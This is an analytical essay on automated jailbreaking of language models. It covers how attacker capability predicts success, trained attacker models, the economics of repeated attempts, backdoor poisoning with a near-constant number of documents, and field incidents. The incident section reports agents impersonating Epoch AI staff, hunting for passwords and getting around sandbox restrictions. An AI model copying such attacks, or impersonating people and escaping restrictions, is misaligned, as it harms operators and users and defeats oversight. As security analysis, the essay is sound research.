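The researchers tested each pair on 50 HarmBench goals with up to four attack methods: PAIR, a tree search, single persuasive messages and Crescendo. Each method had 24 or 25 attempts at each goal, and the goal counted as achieved if HarmBench's own judge accepted any of the replies. The pair's success rate is that of its best method. Both scoring rules favor the attacker. The results are also more informative about single messages than about conversations, because only Crescendo builds up a conversation with the target, and the researchers didn't run it against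 the closed models.

### Three trends

An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The paper reports a rank correlation (1 would mean that the higher-scoring model was always the better attacker) above 0.84 in one place and above 0.88 in another. With PAIR alone, the correlation was 0.67. On a second set of goals, about catastrophic risks, it was 0.62, although every attacker succeeded more often on those goals.

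Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and the tree search when each method had about the same number of messages. Panfilov and colleagues think Crescendo originally succeeded largely because GPT-4 played the attacker. If so, holding a long conversation may require a more capable attacker than rewriting a single message. A more capable judge picked the best of the attacker's messages more reliably, but with 25 attempts to score, this made little difference to how many goals succeeded.

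More capable targets were harder to attack. The highest success rate against a target declined gradually as its score approached 0.62, the score of the strongest attacker, and fell rapidly beyond that. A curve of this shape explained 83% of the variation between targets, but only after the researchers excluded four early Llama models that resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted.

The third trend is that attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in the social-science parts of the exam, which Panfilov and colleagues take to include health, psychology and philosophy, and less strongly with their scores in science and engineering. They speculate that good attackers draw on psychological insight and persuasiveness. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them, and choosing the right answer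 to a psychology question doesn't require persuading anyone. The science scores may also be noisier. Removing one model's refusals raised its chemistry score by 0.18, whereas no model's psychology score moved by more than 0.07. Such noise would weaken the correlation with science even if scientific ability mattered just as much.

### The fitted curve

Panfilov and colleagues describe the relation between capability and success with a formula. It uses the logit, which stretches a share p between 0 and 1 over the whole number line:

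logit(p) = ln [p / (1 − p)]

The capability gap δ is the difference between the attacker's score a and the target's score t on this scale, and success depends on the gap in a straight line:

δ = logit(a) − logit(t)

logit(success rate) = k·δ + b

The slope k measures how fast the success rate rises as the attacker's score increases relative to the target's. The constant b sets the success rate when both models have the same score. The researchers fitted k and b separately for each target.

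For the target Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's appendix gives t = 0.41, k = 1.45 and b = −0.43. The strongest attacker, Qwen 2.5 72B, has a = 0.62. Then

δ = 0.49 − (−0.36) = 0.85

logit(success rate) = 1.45 × 0.85 − 0.43 = 0.80

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−0.80) = 0.69

so the curve predicts that this attacker achieves 69% of the goals. The same calculation for other attackers gives:

| Attacker | MMLU-Pro score | Gap δ | Predicted success |
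|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.19 | −1.09 | 12% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.25 | −0.73 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (a copy of the target without refusals) | 0.40 | −0.04 | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 69% |

The fit for a single target shows only that better attackers do better against it. The target's score is constant within each fit, so it only shifts the curve sideways. Testing whether the gap between the attacker's and target's scores matters requires comparing targets, and differences in safety training greatly complicate that comparison. For example, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 2 70B both score 0.33, but for an attacker with the same score, the fitted curves predict a success rate of 84% against the Qwen model and 5% against the Llama model.

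The closed reasoning models give better evidence that the gap predicts attack success. They all scored higher than every attacker, and a curve fitted only to the Qwen targets closely predicted the success rates of attacks on them. Where the gap was below −3.5 (such as an attacker at 0.19 facing a target at 0.89), no success rate exceeded 20%. But the Qwen curve was the best match among the curves for several model families, and nobody could have known beforehand which family a new model would resemble.

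Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to forecast that human red teamers will lose effectiveness as models overtake them. I would not put much weight on the predicted size of that decline.

The forecast uses a median curve with b = −0.79, which gives 31% success when attacker and target are equally capable. But in the appendix, b is positive for 19 of the 23 targets left after excluding the four outliers, and the median is 1.23, which would give 77%. The forecast also depends on the logit scale. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human would score 0.898 on the exam, and on this scale a target can get very far ahead of the human as its score approaches 1. They also tried the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores, which fitted the existing data slightly better. On that measure, even a target with a perfect score would be only 0.11 ahead of the human, and success would probably decline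 much less.

### Training can outweigh capability

The attackers in that comparison were general-purpose models following instructions. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may fail if someone trains a weak model to be a much stronger attacker, since the training might not change its exam score.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained attackers of this kind, which they call investigators. An investigator reads a description of the wanted reply y and writes a single message x. It first learns from examples to work back from replies to the messages that produced them. Further training then rewards it according to

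reward = log M(y | x)

where M(y | x) is the probability that the target M gives the reply y to the message x. The message earns more as the wanted reply becomes more likely, so the investigator can improve even while the target is still refusing. Another term in the training discourages it from using the same approach every time.

On a subset of AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the investigators succeeded 100% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and 98% against Llama 3.3 70B. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* reports second-hand that investigators with only 1 billion parameters can jailbreak much larger models. Calculating the reward requires probabilities that a black-box attacker can't see, so such an attacker would have to train on an open model first.

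Small trained attackers can also jailbreak more recent targets. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter attacker. When trained with either of the two better methods, it succeeded in 44% to 63% of single attempts at unfamiliar goals against open targets of 31 and 120 billion parameters.

These results are compatible with the curve if training adds a term of its own:

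logit(success rate) = k·δ + b + c

For an untrained attacker, c is zero and general capability predicts the result. Training raises c and shifts the curve upwards, so a small attacker can succeed despite a capability gap that would otherwise make it fail.

The size of c depends on how closely the attack resembles the training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had trained on, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on other kinds. On the logit scale, c is 2.40 for the familiar goals and 0.45 for the unfamiliar ones. With the slope from the worked example, an untrained attacker scoring 0.40 on MMLU-Pro would have to reach about 0.78 to match the gain on familiar goals, but only about 0.48 to match the gain on unfamiliar ones. The comparison is rough because the slope comes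 from a different experiment, but the difference between the two cases is large.

Training also tends to make an attacker repetitive, as Perez and colleagues observed in 2022. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker in three separate runs and rewarded it only for success. Its success kept improving, but the variety of its attacks on a given goal fell to between 61% and 63% of its original level. A narrow attacker may still be enough against a single target, but it is less useful against the next model. Panfilov and colleagues point out that attackers trained on a particular target often transfer poorly to newer ones.

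OpenAI has tried to avoid this narrowness by training an attacker against many targets at once. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. The targets were trained alongside the attacker and learned to resist it. Most of the published results concern prompt injection, in which the attacker, instead of talking to a chatbot, hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page.

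GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 have the same origin, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of training. OpenAI, which made both models, tested them on ten tasks that involved getting an agent to leak data. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones.

### Does each generation endanger the last?

Hagendorff and colleagues warn that successive generations of more capable models may weaken safety overall, because people can use each generation's reasoning abilities to attack the safeguards of earlier, less capable models. They call this "alignment regression" and describe a feedback loop that could degrade the security of "the entire model ecosystem".

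The researchers say they document such a regression, but their experiment wasn't designed to test older and newer attackers from the same developers against the same targets, which is what showing one would require. They compared reasoning attackers with one non-reasoning model, which is a difference in type more than in generation. The targets' resistance didn't follow their age either. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, resisted better than the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B.

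Other evidence does support part of the argument. If a target stays the same while attackers improve, the gap δ grows and attacks succeed more often. In the worked example, Vicuna 13B, a model from 2023, would achieve 18% of the goals against Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 72B, from 2024, would achieve 69%. An attacker scoring 0.80 would achieve 89%, although this extends the curve well beyond the attackers that Panfilov and colleagues tested. Similarly, when Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones.

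More capable attackers reduce safety overall only if they improve faster than targets or if enough old targets remain in use. If attackers and targets improve by the same amount on the logit scale, the gap between them, δ, stays the same, and a new attacker does no better against a new target than an old attacker did against an old one.

#### Newer targets

The results from 2026 don't suggest that attackers are generally gaining an advantage over the models they attack. In a prompt-injection exercise, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, and its success rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. On scenarios and classes of attack left out of that training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test set. The harder sets are probably a better guide to how it would do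 against an attacker that OpenAI hadn't built.

Newer models don't automatically resist attacks better. Later Llama models were less robust than Llama 2, whose unusual robustness came with occasional refusals of harmless requests. In Franco's tests, Fable 5.1 was no harder to attack than Fable 5. A developer's safety work seems to affect resistance at least as much as the model's capability does.

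Panfilov and colleagues tested many attackers of known capability against many targets, and none of these 2026 experiments does the same with current models. GPT-Red comes closest to a test with recent models on both sides, but it is a specially trained attacker from the same company as its targets. The original curve is based on attackers that scored no higher than 0.62, so how well it describes today's stronger attackers is uncertain.

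#### Old models in service

An operator can protect users of an old closed model by replacing it or adding new filters around it. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, but a person who has a copy can remove its refusals without attacking it through conversation. The old models at risk from conversational attacks are therefore those run by someone other than the attacker, such as a shop's chatbot that still uses a model from 2024.

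#### Willing attackers

A capable model is no threat to older ones if it refuses to attack them. Hagendorff and colleagues found that some of their attacker models stopped attacking partway through, and developers can train models to refuse the attacker's role from the start. Such training could delay or prevent the regression for closed models.

A model's refusals offer little protection once its developer has released it openly. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals of all 22 attackers with a small amount of fine-tuning, and found the larger models easier to change than the smaller ones. Several attackers became noticeably worse at following instructions, with one losing 18 points on a test of this, but they kept their general ability. The best open models therefore matter most to the argument, and they may be less capable than the best closed ones.

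Somebody who has a capable open model without refusals can often just ask it for harmful instructions. After the first round of fine-tuning, some of the attacker models answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get the answer from the target, and the researchers had to train them not to. Attacking another chatbot for instructions makes most sense when it can give better ones than the attacker's own model, but the curve predicts the least success in that case. An older, weaker chatbot is worth attacking mainly for what the attacker's own model lacks, such as access to private data, control of software or an audience of other users.

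## How far does automation lower the cost of an attack?

Automation mainly saves a skilled person's time. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red teamers attacked chatbots by hand, and a successful attack took them 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the target. An attacker model can hold a similar conversation for between a few cents and a little over a dollar, and one person can run hundreds of these conversations at once. But the attacker still needs accounts with the target's operator and a capable model that won't refuse the task, and the operator may still notice the attack and block it.

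### People and programs compared

In 2024, human attackers were well ahead of automated ones. Li and colleagues had people attack four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different defence against jailbreaks, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three people tried each request, each for at most 30 minutes. On three of the targets, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, a closed system called CYGNET, they succeeded on 70.4% of the requests, although its developers had reported 0% for earlier automated attacks.

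However, all six automated attacks used single messages, whereas 91.62% of the human attackers' successes took more than one turn. The study therefore shows the advantage of multi-turn conversation at least as much as that of human attackers. The researchers left out Crescendo, the closest automated equivalent, because nobody had released its code. Harassment and bullying, the goals closest to toxic content, were also harder for the automated attacks than for people.

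A year later, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite result in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site where people practise attacking language models, often by getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted with some automation and 47.6% of those they attempted only by hand.

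This comparison probably overstates the advantage of automation. Users decided when to automate, and someone who can program an attack is likely to know more about attacks in general. The researchers also initially labelled every session with ten requests or fewer as manual, so people who gave up quickly counted as manual failures. "Automation" included simple scripts as well as attacker models. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the security company that runs Crucible.

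The most careful comparison of automated and human attackers tested prompt injection rather than conversational attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated search with a public competition of over 500 participants on the same 29 scenarios. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write attacks and succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The participants as a group succeeded in every scenario, but they had many independent starts at each one, while the search had only one. The competition was also expensive, with $14,600 in prizes for the top seven participants and another $200 for each challenge.

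Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kritz and colleagues as evidence that the most capable attacker models match experienced human red teamers. Results since 2024 suggest that a good automated attacker is about as effective as one good human red teamer and less effective than a crowd. None of these experiments compared people with a large reasoning model in the same kind of long conversation with the same chatbots, which would be the most relevant comparison here.

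### Repeated attempts

A program can afford to fail far more often than a person can. On Crucible, automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. Crucible shows the same effect in practice: 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried.

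Real attempts aren't independent, mostly because some goals are much easier than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time on one goal in five and never on the rest. The average is 2% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has achieved almost all of the easy goals and none of the others. The success rate is then 20%, instead of the 87% it would be if every goal had a 2% chance per attempt. Any variation in difficulty lowers the success rate after repeated attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the success probability as unknown, instead of using one value for all goals.

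If the attacker sends the same message to a chatbot that always answers it in the same way, 100 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that published figures therefore mean little unless either the messages or the replies vary at random. The chance that an attempt succeeds can also change during an attack. It rises if the attacker learns from refusals and drops to zero if the operator blocks the account.

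*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) measured how success grows when an attacker sends many slightly different versions of a request. The results fitted a power law,

−log(success rate) = a·N^(−b)

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for each target. To see how much slower this can be, take an attack that starts at 2% and an invented b of 0.3. It would reach 37% after 100 attempts and 61% after 1,000. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the law holds cleanly, and notes that averaging over goals of unequal difficulty produces curves of this shape anyway. Either way, the simple formula is too optimistic for the attacker when p is an average over many goals.

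Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies, after 100 attempts per goal it will have accepted at least one reply for 63% of goals, even if the chatbot never produced anything harmful. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests to Llama 2, a judge that only checked for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%. The stricter judge gave 50%, much closer to the 42% the researchers found by reading the replies informally.

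### What a conversation costs

Model providers usually charge by the token, with one price for the text a model reads and a higher one for the text it writes. In a conversation, both models reread everything so far before each new message. If the attacker's messages have u tokens and the replies v, then over n rounds the target reads

n·u + [n(n − 1)/2]·(u + v)

tokens. The second term grows with the square of n, so long conversations are disproportionately expensive. The attacker model reads n·w + [n(n − 1)/2]·(u + v) tokens, where w is the length of its instructions.

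There is little published data on these lengths. Hagendorff and colleagues give an average only for one wordy type of attacker message, 532 tokens, with a maximum of 8,001. The estimate below assumes 500 tokens per message, 1,000 per reply, 1,000 for the instructions and 1,000 of hidden reasoning before each message, which the provider charges as written text. Over ten rounds, the two models then read 150,000 tokens and write 25,000. Prices vary widely between models and change often, so the table uses three assumed price levels, not any company's price list:

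| Assumed price per million tokens (read / written) | Three rounds | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 / $2 | $0.02 | $0.13 |
| $2 / $10 | $0.10 | $0.55 |
| $5 / $25 | $0.26 | $1.38 |

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AMT-X*, ran 42 attack conversations against six chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, and paid 6.7 cents for each. The conversations lasted three rounds on average, and the cost falls within the table's range of 2 to 26 cents for that length. About two thirds of the money went to the target's provider. An attacker with a free account would pay only for the attacker model.

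Neither figure includes the cost of a judge, which can exceed that of the attack. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a system that searches for new attack strategies automatically, three judges scored every reply and accounted for 54% to 72% of the budget. An attacker can save this money by having the attacker model assess the replies, as GOAT does.

#### The cost of a success

What matters to an attacker is the cost of a success, which *TRACE* (2026) calculates as

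cost per success = average cost per attempt / success rate

Automated attacks on a weak target cost very little. In one run by Shen and colleagues, each conversation cost 6.7 cents and 78.6% of the attacks obtained complete, usable instructions, so each success cost about 8.5 cents. The run covered only seven goals. The true cost per success may also be somewhat higher, because the judges had wrongly flagged about 36% of harmless replies in a small pilot.

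Against a strong target, automation can lose its cost advantage over a person. At 55 cents per conversation and a 2% success rate, each success costs $27.50. A red teamer paid an assumed $40 an hour, who needs 12.6 to 17.3 minutes per success, costs $8.40 to $11.53. Automation is therefore cheaper only if more than about 5% to 7% of conversations succeed. This comparison favors the person, because the human times leave out failed attempts and come from targets that people found fairly easy. Still, it suggests that lower cost per success isn't the main benefit of automation. One person would need 250 hours to hold a thousand 15-minute conversations, while a program can run them in parallel.

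Preparing an attack is also becoming cheaper. The two searches in *AutoRISE* needed no human labelling and cost $115.85 in model fees over about 15 hours. Testing the resulting attacks on another chatbot then cost $1 to $3. A message that works once is easy to find, but one that works every time costs more, and most of the expense lies in showing that it will keep working. *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that cost as the price per attempt, multiplied by the number of candidate messages tried and by the number of attempts needed to show that a candidate is reliable.

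Cheaper tokens don't lower the cost of access. Shen and colleagues list session length limits, rate limits and monitoring for unusual conversations as practical constraints on attackers. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker needs an average of 50 conversations for one success. If the operator closes each account after five conversations, the attacker needs ten accounts, and buying and setting them up may well cost more than the model fees.

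### The price of poisoning a chatbot

For toxicity injection, the cost depends on whether the attacker needs a certain share of the training conversations or a certain number. To make up a share s of the data alongside N ordinary conversations, the attacker has to hold

sN / (1 − s)

conversations. These can be short and simple. Suppose each has five toxic messages of 50 tokens, replies of 100 tokens and instructions of 500, with no reasoning and no charge for using the target. At the middle price level, the attacker model then costs about one cent per conversation. Suppose also that the operator retrains once a month and that an account can hold 20 conversations a day without being closed:

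| Ordinary conversations per month | Needed | False conversations | Model fees | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 10,101 | $106 | 17 |
| 1 million | 30% | 428,571 | $4,500 | 715 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1,010,101 | $10,606 | 1,684 |
| 100 million | 30% | 42.9 million | $450,000 | 71,429 |
| Any number | 250 conversations | 250 | $2.63 | 1 |

The two shares are injection rates from the experiment by Weeks and colleagues. A busy chatbot's size protects it well if an attacker must supply a certain share of its conversations, but not at all if 250 conversations are enough. In the first case, the protection comes more from the number of accounts the attacker would need than from the fees.

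#### A near-constant number of documents

The figure of 250 comes from the largest experiment so far, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document was meant to teach the model a backdoor that made it write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the poison made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

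Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset planted documents making up a smaller share of the training data. The researchers conclude that such attacks get easier as models grow, because attackers have more places to plant documents in a bigger data set but need about the same number of them.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to dialog-based learning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor. The number of poisoned examples determined how well it worked, in both this model and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

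Later work supports the principle but not the number 250. In *SilentCall* (2026), which planted a backdoor in a model that operates software, no attack worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that a simple phrase backdoor needed between 640 and 896 examples, while a subtler behaviour needed about 60,000. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 50,000 documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens had almost no effect. That last result comes from only one training run per setting, but it suggests that harder behaviours need many more examples.

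Adding clean data may even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small poisoned set could fail to create a backdoor on its own but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The model learns from the clean examples that the trigger distinguishes them from the poisoned ones.

#### Why user dialogue may differ

Chat messages are less effective for poisoning than documents. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the attacker wrote all of the text. If the amount of text matters, an attacker who sends five 50-token messages per conversation would need 1,680 conversations to deliver as much text as 250 documents. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of training steps with poisoned data matters more, in which case this conversion is wrong.

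The trigger makes a bigger difference. Training pushes a model to reproduce the frequencies in its data. No ordinary user writes the trigger, so every example of how to respond to it comes from the attacker, however large the data set is. Without a trigger, the attacker's toxic replies are mixed in with all the polite replies to harmless remarks. If one in a thousand replies to harmless remarks is toxic, a model that learned its data perfectly would be toxic about once in a thousand times, and doubling the number of polite conversations would about halve that rate. By this reasoning, a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough to create a backdoor, but making a model abuse ordinary users requires poisoning a certain share of the data.

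Rude messages may be an intermediate case. Weeks and colleagues simulated only polite users, so nearly all examples of how to answer an insult came from the attacker. This may be why an injection rate of 1% was enough to affect replies to rude messages. Real users who swear at chatbots would supply competing examples. The experiment can't show whether the share or the number of injected conversations matters, because the researchers kept the total at 24,000 and a rate of 1% therefore always meant 240.

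If an operator trains on a fixed-size random sample of conversations, the attacker also needs more poisoned conversations as the chatbot's traffic grows. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a month and the operator trains on a random million of them. To get 250 poisoned conversations into the sample, the attacker needs about 25,000 in total. Under the assumptions above, that would still cost only about $260 but would take 42 accounts. Filters and later safety training could further raise the number of poisoned conversations needed. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training, though continued training on clean text gradually weakened one of them.

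### Who benefits

A skilled person who wants one answer from one chatbot gains little from automation. On Crucible, manual solutions typically took 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones, partly because people tend to solve easy challenges by hand. Automation helps an unskilled person with ready-made instructions much more.

Automation saves the most for attackers who pursue many goals or target many chatbots, because they can spread the cost of preparation over all of them. Among outsiders, this favours organised attackers who can also obtain accounts in bulk. Someone who wants to poison a chatbot is in a similar position, because toxic messages cost almost nothing to produce but it is hard to get enough of them into the training data.

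Developers benefit most from automation, because a red team testing its own chatbot has no access costs and pays little more than the price of the tokens.

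## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Parts of this attack have happened outside the laboratory, but none of the cases here is a confirmed example of a language model getting a public chatbot to produce toxic output. Users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages in 2016, but according to Microsoft those users were people. In two cases from 2026, language models posed as people while talking to an AI assistant. Both happened during tests by companies that study AI security or safety, and neither was an attempt to produce toxic content.

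### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 as an experiment in conversation. BBC's *Tay* describes it as a chatbot for people aged 18 to 24 that quickly turned into a Holocaust denier, and Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it had posted more than 96,000 tweets by then. That is more than one a second, too fast for anyone at Microsoft to have read each tweet before it was posted. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) reports that Microsoft deleted about the same number, so the 96,000 figure doesn't count only offensive tweets.

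Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and he took full responsibility for it. The statement is good evidence that people attacked Tay and exploited a flaw in it, but the coordination is Microsoft's claim.

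Lee didn't say what the flaw was. The usual explanation is that Tay learned its racism from Twitter users. PCWorld wrote at the time that "many believe" that users asked Tay to repeat offensive sentences and that Tay both repeated them and added them to its vocabulary.

The first half of this explanation has better support than the second. The Hacker News also reports that Tay repeated some of the offensive tweets on request and composed others itself. A program can repeat a sentence without learning anything from it, so the repeated tweets were a form of elicitation. They reached other people only because Tay posted in public.

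The tweets that Tay composed itself are harder to explain. Tay may have learned from its users within hours, which would make this a case of toxicity injection. It may also have picked up the abuse from the conversation it was having, or from text that Microsoft had used to build it. Microsoft's statement doesn't make clear which of these happened.

### Codewall's agent and a recruiter's assistant

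In March 2026, a language model apparently held a long adversarial conversation with a commercial assistant. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* reports the incident as described by Codewall, a security startup. Codewall used an autonomous agent to attack Jack & Jill, a London recruiting platform with two voice assistants. "Jack" helps people look for jobs, and "Jill" helps companies fill them.

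The agent first used ordinary hacking, combining four software flaws within an hour to gain full administrator access to a company's account. It also found that the platform gave out the connection details for its voice system without requiring a login. Codewall says the agent then tested that system without being told to. It used a text-to-speech program to talk to Jack for 28 rounds, starting with harmless questions while posing as a candidate and ending with jailbreak attempts.

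Jack's guardrails held, according to Codewall, although the assistant made up a lot of information elsewhere in the conversation. When the agent claimed to be Donald Trump and to be making a $500 million acquisition, Jack addressed it as "Mr. President". Accepting this claim was not harmful in itself, but it would matter more in an assistant that gave users access or information based on who they said they were.

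All of this comes from Codewall, and nobody has published an independent check. Codewall sells security services, so it gains from a dramatic story, though a report that the guardrails held is less useful to it than a successful jailbreak would have been. Its record makes the account somewhat more credible. A few days earlier, it had announced that it had broken into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, and gained access to a database of 46.5 million chat messages. McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability but said a forensic investigation had found no unauthorised access to client data. Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst, thought the attack was technically plausible but that Codewall had overstated what it had demonstrated.

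Even if the account is accurate, one conversation is weak evidence of how safe Jack is. Comparing the agent's two methods is more informative, because it got full access to a company's account through software flaws but got nothing forbidden from 28 rounds of conversation. A real attacker who wanted candidates' data or control of job listings would not have needed to persuade the assistant.

### Gemini agents and Epoch AI

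In October 2026, during tests by the safety company Trajectory Labs, AI agents posed as employees of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's incident report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, describes three events in which agents probed its site and impersonated its staff. According to Epoch AI, no private data was accessed.

Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, according to the fullest press account, TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. The problems did not exist, and the agents had repeated instructions never to stop or give up. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI did not independently verify.

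On 20 October, about 40 agents began looking for administrators' passwords and the benchmark's private evaluation logs. Epoch AI noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. The agents sent 487 messages in three hours. In some they posed as Epoch AI employees, and in others as engineers or reviewers with an interest in the benchmark. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports 80 agents, possibly because it counts more of the tests.

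Those messages went to people, but in another part of the tests, agents impersonated employees to persuade an AI assistant to reveal protected data. This is the closest match to an automated attacker, because one language model was trying to get forbidden output from another. TecnoAndroid describes these as attempts and does not report whether any worked, or whether the assistant was on the real site or a copy.

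According to Trajectory Labs' account in the Tom's Hardware article *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, nobody had told the agents to impersonate anyone. In the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues, by contrast, the attackers had detailed instructions for persuading a target. The Trajectory Labs tests suggest that a capable agent may impersonate someone in order to reach some other goal. But the impossible task and the order never to give up pushed the agents hard toward impersonation, so the tests don't show how often this would happen in normal use.

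The agents also turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, where they exchanged information about weaknesses and methods of attack. One agent described a way past the restrictions on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, and another used that method to get a password and complete its task. Attackers that pool their results can all benefit from a single success, but in most laboratory studies of conversational attacks, the attacker starts each conversation without knowledge of the others.

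Trajectory Labs had not asked for Epoch AI's consent before the first test. It found the problem when it reread the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations moved the tests to a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents got around the restrictions and reached the real one again. Epoch AI agreed to take part in further experiments from 26 October, knowing that the agents would have internet access. These led to more than 65,000 further requests and more impersonation. On 2 November, Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests of this kind.

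### Attacks by people with something to gain

Codewall and Trajectory Labs were both running tests. Evidence about real attackers is thinner, and most of it concerns aims other than toxic output.

Meta admitted in June 2026 that its support assistant had been talked into granting access to Instagram accounts. The harm was loss of control over accounts, not abusive replies. The case shows that conversation can be enough to get something valuable out of a deployed assistant, but it isn't clear whether a language model wrote any of the messages. A person could have written them all, so the case doesn't show that anyone has automated the process.

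Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has recorded what appears to be a hostile autonomous agent. AWS runs tens of thousands of decoy servers that imitate commonly attacked systems. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty*, a Czech report, describes an intruder that read the descriptions of a decoy's tools and used one correctly within 348 milliseconds to steal false credentials. The intruder then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. When one method of copying out data failed, it tried another.

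This intruder attacked a server with software tools and did not converse with a chatbot. AWS also recorded an attempt to manipulate other people's AI agents through text. In August 2026, an unknown attacker tried to plant false tool descriptions on another decoy, with hidden instructions for any agent that connected to it to send out passwords, write ransomware or ignore its safety rules. No agent loaded the descriptions, and AWS thinks the attacker was only testing the technique. The method resembles memory poisoning more than conversation, because the attacker leaves text for a model to find later.

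Attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. AWS thinks the attackers probably want to get cloud passwords and run their own models and agents at someone else's expense. If so, some of them can run automated attacks without paying the usual model fees.

#### Conversations in bulk

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its chatbot Claude. Anthropic said the companies wanted to train their own models on Claude's replies so that the models would acquire its abilities, a practice called distillation.

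The numbers are large enough to matter for toxicity injection. At five exchanges per conversation, 16 million exchanges would make 3.2 million conversations, though not necessarily within one month. By the earlier estimate, about a million conversations would supply 1% of a month's training data for a chatbot with 100 million ordinary conversations a month. Supplying 30% would require three times as many accounts as Anthropic reported.

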